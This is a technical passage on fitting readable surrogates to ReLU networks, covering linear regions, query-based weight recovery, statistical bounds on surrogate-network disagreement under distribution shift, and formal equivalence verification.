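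Entering a new region may barely change the output. In the three-unit network, the formula changes from $2x_1-1$ to $3x_1-1.8$ at $x_1=0.8$, but at $x_1=0.85$ the new formula gives 0.75 where the old one would give 0.70. Özkan and Hirsch found extreme cases in one trained network, where switches changed the slope of the output by about one part in a billion. Hanin and Rolnick found that the typical distance from a point to the nearest boundary was between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. With 64 units, that is 0.006 to 0.023, so a small change to an input often leads into another region. No small surrogate could follow the network if every such step changed the output much.

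The number of regions is a poor guide to how closely a linear formula can match a network. Eshbaugh's housing network also had 128 units in one layer, so if it used all eight features, it too had about 1.5 trillion regions, unless its hyperplanes were specially arranged. Yet a single linear formula reached an $R^2$ of about 0.65 against its outputs for middle-income districts.

Matching a classifier is easier still, because the surrogate only has to agree on the class. Suppose the network outputs yes when $a+b>0.4$. The plane has ten linear regions but only two decision regions, one for each answer, and the boundary between them has three straight parts. Serra and Ramalingam mention a result by Nguyen and others in which each class occupies a single connected region, however many linear regions it contains. The result applies mainly to certain networks with leaky ReLUs, which output a small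 multiple of a negative total instead of zero. A decision region can still have a complicated shape, so a tree may need many tests to follow it.

### Recovering the network from its creases

The regions share weights, which is the strongest objection to assuming that each region needs its own query. A network with 10 inputs and one layer of 64 units has 769 weights and constants, and these determine the formulas in all 184 billion regions. Someone who can work out those 769 numbers doesn't need to query every region.

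For example, querying the three-unit network with $x_2$ fixed at 0.5 and $x_1$ at 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 gives outputs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2. The first two points lie on the line $2x_1-1$ and the last two on $3x_1-1.8$. If there is only one crease between 0.7 and 0.9, it must be where these lines meet, at $x_1=0.8$. Changing $x_2$ slightly on each side of the crease doesn't change the output, so neither formula depends on $x_2$. Crossing the crease therefore adds $x_1-0.8$ to the formula, which is what unit $c$ contributes when it switches on.

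A first-layer boundary is a flat hyperplane, so measuring it in one place determines it everywhere. A long enough straight line crosses every such boundary that isn't parallel to it once. With 10 inputs, measuring the linear formulas on both sides of a boundary takes 22 queries. If locating each boundary takes another 50, then 64 units require about 4,600 queries.

The crease alone doesn't show which side the unit is active on, because $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$ bend in the same place by the same amount. For 64 units, there are $2^{64}$ combinations of sides to test. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) describes how a later technique, neuron wiggling, solved this problem and reduced the computing time for deep networks to a polynomial in their size.

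Bends in the boundaries reveal the weights of deeper layers. The second-layer unit above has the boundary $x_1+x_2=1.4$ until $b$ switches on, and then the boundary becomes $x_1=0.7$. The coefficients therefore change from $(1,1)$ to a multiple of $(1,0)$. Since $b$ has weights $(1,-1)$, adding $c$ times those weights to $(1,1)$ gives $(1+c,1-c)$, which is a multiple of $(1,0)$ only when $c=1$. The connection from $b$ therefore has weight 1, on a scale where the connection from $a$ also has weight 1.

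Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that the arrangement of regions determines a deep network's architecture, weights and constants, apart from changes that don't affect its output, such as reordering units. Their algorithm approximates the region boundaries using only queries, and they used it to recover both trained and untrained networks. A related 2020 method by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumes the architecture is known, while Rolnick and Kording's needs many more queries, according to *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023). Daniely and Granot developed an exact polynomial-time algorithm for three-layer networks. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends query-based recovery to units that learn their own slope for negative totals, using a polynomial number of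 queries.

### Where exact recovery stops

These methods work best when the network returns precise numbers. If it returns only a class, queries can't reveal the creases inside each decision region, so a copier has to look for bends in the decision boundary instead. *Beyond Scalar Probes* describes an early method that needed a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time, and a later one that was polynomial in both. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether the later method's computing time is polynomial.

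*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports recovering image classifiers with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each, using only the class labels they output. The copies agreed with the targets on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. But the method misses units that are never or almost never on, and the random inputs do not resemble the training images. A unit that switches on only for rare inputs may not affect the output on any of the 100,000, but it can matter for the inputs that activate it.

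*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that partial recovery may not produce a useful classifier, even when it finds the direction of many units' weights accurately. Several steps in its experiments needed information that queries can't supply, such as the outputs of hidden units, so the paper calls its results "assisted extraction".

Rounding can also hide creases, which are usually found by comparing outputs a tiny step apart. If the network rounds its outputs, the difference may vanish. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) avoids tiny steps when recovering the ReLU part of a transformer block, the repeated component of a language model. It fits a network twice as wide as the target to the target's outputs, then uses that network's boundaries as the starting point for a copy of the right width. The method covers only one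 of a language model's many blocks.

Even when recovery succeeds, it produces another neural network that is as hard to read as the first, so an owner who already has the weights gains nothing. A few thousand queries may be enough to learn everything about the network with 10 inputs and 64 units, because its regions share weights. A tree's leaves don't share weights, so each needs its own formula. To match that network exactly, a tree with a linear formula in every leaf would need at least one leaf for each of the 184 billion regions, which is too many to read however many queries are made.

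## What can a limited number of queries guarantee in high dimensions?

A readable surrogate usually only approximates the network, so a guarantee can at most limit how often, or by how much, the two differ. A few thousand random queries are enough to establish such a limit, even when inputs have thousands of features, as long as later inputs come from the same distribution as the queries. Establishing a limit that holds for other distributions, or for every input, can take more queries than anyone could make.

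### No disagreements in 3,000 queries

Suppose we finish fitting a surrogate, then draw $n$ fresh inputs independently from a distribution $P$, and the surrogate matches the network on all of them. If the two disagreed on a share $\varepsilon$ of $P$, this would happen with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Any rate that makes this probability less than 5% is implausible, so with 95% confidence

$$\varepsilon\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

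For 3,000 queries the limit is 0.1%. The formula does not include the number of features or the size of the network, because each query is like one toss of a biased coin, where only the bias matters.

Lowering the upper limit on the disagreement rate takes many more queries, but their number is predictable. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million queries without a disagreement. A single disagreement in 3,000 queries raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. For a controller, the states within a run depend on one another, so we have to count whole runs instead of individual states. If 3,000 independent runs contain no disagreement, at most about 0.1% of all runs contain one.

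A limit on disagreement can also help bound the network's error rate. Wherever the network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. If the surrogate errs on at most 8% of inputs and disagrees with the network on at most 0.1%, the network errs on at most 8.1%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) builds such guarantees for models too complex to analyse directly, using their disagreement with a simpler model on unlabelled data.

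Published claims that two models are equivalent often lack such support. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Such a claim needs a stated margin, a test and a large enough sample, but none of the 17 could be checked against a standard its author had set.

### Why the fitting queries don't count

The calculation assumes that we chose the surrogate before seeing the answers. If we pick it from $K$ candidates because it matches all $n$ answers, any of the $K$ could have matched by luck. To keep the total chance of being misled below 5%, we need $K(1-\varepsilon)^n\le 0.05$, so the limit becomes roughly

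$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\ln(20K)}{n}.$$

With 50 features and 100 possible thresholds for each, there are about $2\times10^{67}$ trees with 15 tests. If one of them matches all 3,000 answers used to choose it, the limit is 5.3% instead of 0.1%.

Even that weaker limit requires queries drawn from $P$. Active sampling chooses queries where candidate surrogates disagree or near a boundary, so agreement on those queries does not give the agreement rate under $P$. The simplest remedy is to reserve some queries for a single final test and draw them from $P$.

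Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, followed this rule when extracting circuits from a language model about the size of GPT-2. A circuit is a subset of the model's connections that should reproduce its behaviour on one narrow task, such as choosing the right closing bracket. The first bracket circuit was exact on the 256 prompts used to select it, so reusing them as a test would have shown no errors, but it was right on only 247 of 256 new prompts. Somani then added all the used prompts to the selection data and repeated the process with new test prompts. The second circuit was right on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads and so barely simplified the model.

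### Correcting for chosen test inputs

A final test can still choose its queries if it corrects for the choice, much as importance weights do in active sampling. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, start with a pool of $N$ unlabelled test inputs and can afford labels for only $M$. Applied to fidelity, their estimate of the disagreement rate between a surrogate $g$ and a network $f$ is

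$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\mathbb 1[g(x_m)\ne f(x_m)],\qquad v_m=1+(r_m-1)\,\frac{N-M}{a_m-1}.$$

Here $a_m=N-m+1$ is the number of inputs still available at the $m$-th pick. The ratio $r_m$ is the probability of picking the chosen input uniformly at random, $1/a_m$, divided by the probability that the test would pick it. If the test picks uniformly, every weight $v_m$ is 1 and the estimate is the plain average. Inputs that the test is more likely to pick get lower weights.

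For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs look suspicious, and we spend 200 of 400 queries on them. Suspicious inputs get a weight of about 0.2 and the others about 1.8. If we find 40 disagreements, all among the suspicious inputs, the raw disagreement rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is $40\times0.2/400=2\%$. Its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 400 queries spread evenly over the pool.

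Kossen and colleagues identify suspicious inputs by using a second model to estimate how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each one. They generally advise against using the tested model itself, since it can never disagree with its own predictions. We could test a tree by fitting a random forest to the network's earlier outputs and favouring inputs on which the forest and the tree differ.

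Choosing test inputs is less useful for showing that disagreements are very rare. If all 400 queries had found none, the 200 ordinary ones would put an upper limit of about 1.5% on the disagreement rate among ordinary inputs. Drawing all 400 uniformly from the pool would have limited the rate across the whole pool to 0.75%. The correction also fails if some inputs have no chance of being selected.

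### When the inputs change

All these limits apply to the distribution that the queries came from. Let $p$ be the density of that distribution and $p'$ the density of the inputs the surrogate meets later. If $D$ is the set of inputs on which surrogate and network disagree, the new disagreement rate is

$$\varepsilon'=\int_D p'(x)\,dx=\int_D\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx\le w\,\varepsilon,\qquad w=\max_x\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}.$$

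Suppose smokers make up 1% of the queries and 20% of later patients, and nothing else changes. The largest density ratio $w$ is then 20, so a limit of 0.1% becomes 2%. If some later inputs have zero density under the query distribution, $w$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

With many features, small changes in each can make the ratio enormous. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly over a box with 50 features, and we widen the range of every feature by 20%. The volume grows by a factor of $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. A query drawn uniformly from the new box has an 83% chance of being within the old range on any one feature, but only about one query in 9,100 is within it on all 50. With 3,000 queries, the chance that none lands in the old box is 72%.

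A disagreement rate of 0.1% over the new box therefore guarantees nothing about the old one, because 0.1% of the new box is about nine times the volume of the old box. The surrogate could be wrong on every input that used to occur. To limit disagreement in the old box to 1%, we would need about 2.7 million queries in the new box without a disagreement. Testing only in the old box likewise guarantees nothing about the new one, since the old box is only 1/9,100 of its volume.

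If we know both distributions, we can draw each query from either box with equal probability. The density of the mixture is then at least half that of each distribution, so $w$ is at most 2. If 3,000 such queries produce no disagreements, we can bound the disagreement rate at 0.2% in each box. Using the total variation distance from the earlier section on input models would guarantee only about 50% fidelity on the old box. For ten possible shifts, dividing the queries equally among them gives $w=10$, regardless of the number of features. This approach can't cover a shift that was left out of the mixture.

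The same reasoning applies to queries that describe impossible inputs. Burger generated artificial census records by adding noise to real ones, and 72.9% broke a physical constraint, for example with a negative age or negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not help (73.2%). Of 3,000 such queries, only about 800 would describe possible people. If none of the 3,000 shows a disagreement, the upper limit on the disagreement rate for possible people is about 0.37%, not 0.1%. This limit applies only to people distributed like the generated ones.

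### Agreement on every input

A limit on the rate of disagreement allows rare inputs on which surrogate and network differ widely. To rule those out with queries alone, we need an assumption about what happens between queries. Suppose the outputs are numerical and the difference $h=f-g$ has a bounded slope, so that

$$|h(x)-h(y)|\le L\max_i|x_i-y_i|.$$

Let every feature run from 0 to 1, and divide the box into small cubes of side $2r$. If we query the centre of each cube and find no difference, then $|h|$ is at most $Lr$ everywhere, because no input is further than $r$ from a centre. Keeping the difference within a tolerance $\tau$ requires $r=\tau/L$, which takes

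$$\left(\frac{L}{2\tau}\right)^d$$

queries for $d$ features, assuming $L/(2\tau)$ is a whole number. The count grows like $(1/\tau)^d$.

No other choice of queries can do better under this assumption alone. With fewer queries than cubes, at least one cube has no query inside it. The network could have a spike there that rises with slope $L$ from zero at the cube's faces to a height of $\tau$ at the centre. Our answers would be the same with or without the spike. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because we find no difference between the network and the surrogate wherever we query. ReLU networks can produce such spikes, as Jagielski and colleagues showed with networks that output zero almost everywhere.

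The table uses $L=1$ and $\tau=0.1$. Its last column connects this argument to random sampling. If the surrogate and the network differ by more than the tolerance on at most 0.1% of the box, then every input is within a distance of about $0.001^{1/d}$ of an input where they agree to within the tolerance.

| Features | Queries for agreement everywhere | Distance to an agreeing input after random testing |
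|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 0.50 |
| 50 | $8.9\times10^{34}$ | 0.87 |

With two features, 3,000 random queries without a disagreement also come close to a worst-case guarantee, since the difference between the network and the surrogate can exceed the tolerance by at most about 0.03. With 50 features, the difference could exceed the tolerance by 0.87. These numbers are worse for networks with slopes well above 1, as real networks often have.

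### Assumptions that reduce the number of queries

The exponent is $d$ because the difference may depend on all the features in any way. If it depends on only two of the 50 features and we know which, 25 queries are enough. An owner can establish this from the weights, for example if all first-layer weights on the other 48 features are zero. Someone who can only query the network can change those 48 features at random and see whether the output changes, but this again gives only a limit on how often it does.

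If real inputs lie on a surface with few dimensions, our queries only need to cover that surface. The two thermometers always agree when both work, so their readings lie on a line, which takes five queries to cover instead of the 25 needed for the square. But the guarantee then holds only on that line, so it doesn't apply if a thermometer breaks and the readings no longer agree.

Known structure can help even when every feature matters. Suppose the surrogate and the network are both sums of 50 functions, one per feature. We can query one starting point and then change one feature at a time to each of its four other grid values. This takes $1+50\times4=201$ queries and keeps the difference within the same tolerance of 0.1, because the errors for the individual features add up to at most $Lr$. A general ReLU network does not have this additive structure, but knowing its architecture also helps.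 This is why a few thousand queries can recover a small one-layer network despite its billions of linear regions.

### Threshold rules on a slanted boundary

Queries are not the only cost that can grow with dimension. The surrogate may also need more rules. Garrido-Merchán analysed this for lists of rules that compare single features with thresholds. Each feature has $B$ bins that are equally likely under the distribution of inputs, so the thresholds form a grid, and a rule list gives the same output throughout each cell. Let $\varepsilon_B$ be the disagreement rate of the best such list. If the inputs have a bounded density $\rho$ and the network's decision boundary has a finite area $A$, then under some further technical conditions

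$$\varepsilon_B\le\frac{C\rho A}{B}$$

for a constant $C$. Only cells that the boundary crosses can contain disagreements. They all lie within a distance of order $1/B$ from the boundary, so together they hold a share of inputs of that order.

A second result shows that the rate can't be improved when the boundary is a slanted plane and the inputs are uniform, because the error is then at least $c/B$ for some constant $c$. The boundary also crosses on the order of $B^{d-1}$ cells. In a numerical check with two, three and four features, doubling $B$ roughly halved the error and multiplied the number of crossed cells by about 2, 4 and 7.5, respectively.

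The thermometer network outputs yes when $x_1+x_2>1$, and this boundary cuts $B$ cells in half. The best list is wrong on half of each of these cells, so its error is $B\cdot\frac{1}{2B^2}=\frac{1}{2B}$, or 5% with ten bins.

The paper's abstract goes further and states that a slanted boundary requires on the order of $B^{d-1}$ rules. However, the proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many of them. The proof also assumes only that at least two features have nonzero weights. Suppose the thermometer network has 48 more features that don't affect its output. With ten bins, the boundary crosses $10^{49}$ cells. Nine rules of the form "yes if $x_1\ge k/10$ and $x_2\ge 1-k/10$", with $k$ from 1 to 9, and a default of "no" still achieve the lowest possible error of 5%. Each rule covers all values of the other features because it places no conditions on them.

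The claim about rules is therefore false as stated. Something close to it may hold when all the features carry similar weight, but proving it would require counting rules. The relevant number is how many features the boundary depends on together, rather than how many the input has, so the theorem alone doesn't show that LunarLander's eight features cause the remaining gap on that task.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a ReLU network into a tree whose tests compare weighted sums of features with zero, so one test can represent a slanted boundary exactly instead of approximating it with a staircase. The conversion uses the network's weights and needs no queries. But the tree branches on which units are active, so a large network can still produce an unreadable tree.

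### Proving agreement over a whole region

Software with access to the network's weights can sometimes determine whether the surrogate and the network agree on every input in an infinite set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, whereas a verifier searches a whole region for a counterexample and has a proof if it shows that none can exist. Such a proof holds for every distribution inside the region, so density ratios no longer matter.

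A verifier can compare a decision tree with a network one leaf at a time. Each leaf covers a box of inputs and gives one output there, so the verifier only has to check whether the network can give a different output inside that box. In the thermometer example, the leaf $x_1\le0.5$ outputs no, and a verifier might return $(0.4,0.8)$, where the network outputs yes.

Each check can still be hard. Comparing two trees is easy, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out, because software can go through their leaves in polynomial time. But Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether the networks' outputs always stay within a given tolerance of each other was already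 known to be coNP-complete.

In an early paper, *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) gave the whole problem to a general-purpose logic solver and ran into limits on network size. Teuber and colleagues instead compare a network with a pruned version of itself, so the two are already very similar. Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks the possible difference between the two networks layer by layer. The table shows how many cases VeryDiff settled, along with the proofs found by α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier.

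| Networks | Requirement | Proofs by VeryDiff | Counterexamples by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Outputs within a tolerance | 150 | 153 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | Outputs within a tolerance, near given images | 352 | 62 | 175 |
| Particle collisions | Same class where the original is confident | 77 | not compared | 18 |

The standard collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 units, which is tiny by current standards. Teuber and colleagues write that it is typically impossible to prove that a pruned network predicts the same class as the original over large regions, because pruning always changes some of the network's behaviour. They therefore require agreement only where the original network's confidence exceeds a threshold. This restriction resembles letting a surrogate abstain, and would suit a surrogate well.

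The layer-by-layer method would not work for a tree surrogate. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as taking two networks of the same structure, and a tree has no layers to match with the network's. Similar structure also lets *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) address much larger models, because it compares two implementations of one model, which should perform the same calculation.

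*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a more general procedure that splits a region until both networks are linear on each piece, then compares their formulas. It can also map exactly where the two differ by more than a tolerance. The procedure always finishes in theory, but the number of pieces can be as large as the counts in the previous section. Programs that check a network's actual code, including rounding, have even more trouble. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), their success rate fell to single digits on benchmarks with whole networks.

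Somani's study comes closest to checking a readable surrogate. A short program for choosing a closing quotation mark agreed with a circuit on every example used to fit the program. A solver then found a three-symbol input for which the program output a double quote and the circuit output a single quote. A program for a bracket task passed the same check over its whole domain. The solver checked small ReLU networks fitted to imitate the circuits, not the circuits themselves.

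Somani also proved that a circuit in a model about the size of GPT-2 matched a simple reference program on 1,280 listed prompts. To make the proof feasible, Somani had to remove the model's normalization steps and replace attention heads with programs, so the result does not apply to the original model. Running the circuit and the reference program on all 1,280 prompts would have shown the same match. But Somani also used the solver to prove that the circuit's choices stay the same under small continuous changes inside the model, which no list of queries can cover.

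*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that two networks differ by at most a tolerance on at least a stated share of a region. It can handle pruned networks by filling the gaps with zeros. In the paper's one-feature example, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between $0.09x-0.45$ and $0.03x+0.40$. The method certifies a difference of at most 0.5 on at least 23.6% of inputs, up from 13.9% with an older inequality. But these bounds imply that the difference is within 0.5 whenever $x$ is above −0.56, which is 78% of inputs. This kind of certificate can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample, but it can be far weaker than what a few thousand queries would show.

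For a small tree, we can combine proof with sampling. Suppose a verifier proves that the tree and the network agree on 14 of 16 leaves but runs out of time on the other two, which receive 5% of real inputs. We can estimate that share from unlabelled data without querying the network. If 3,000 fresh queries in those two leaves show no disagreement, the overall disagreement rate is at most 0.1% of 5%, or 0.005%. Sampling alone would need about 60,000 queries to establish the same limit.
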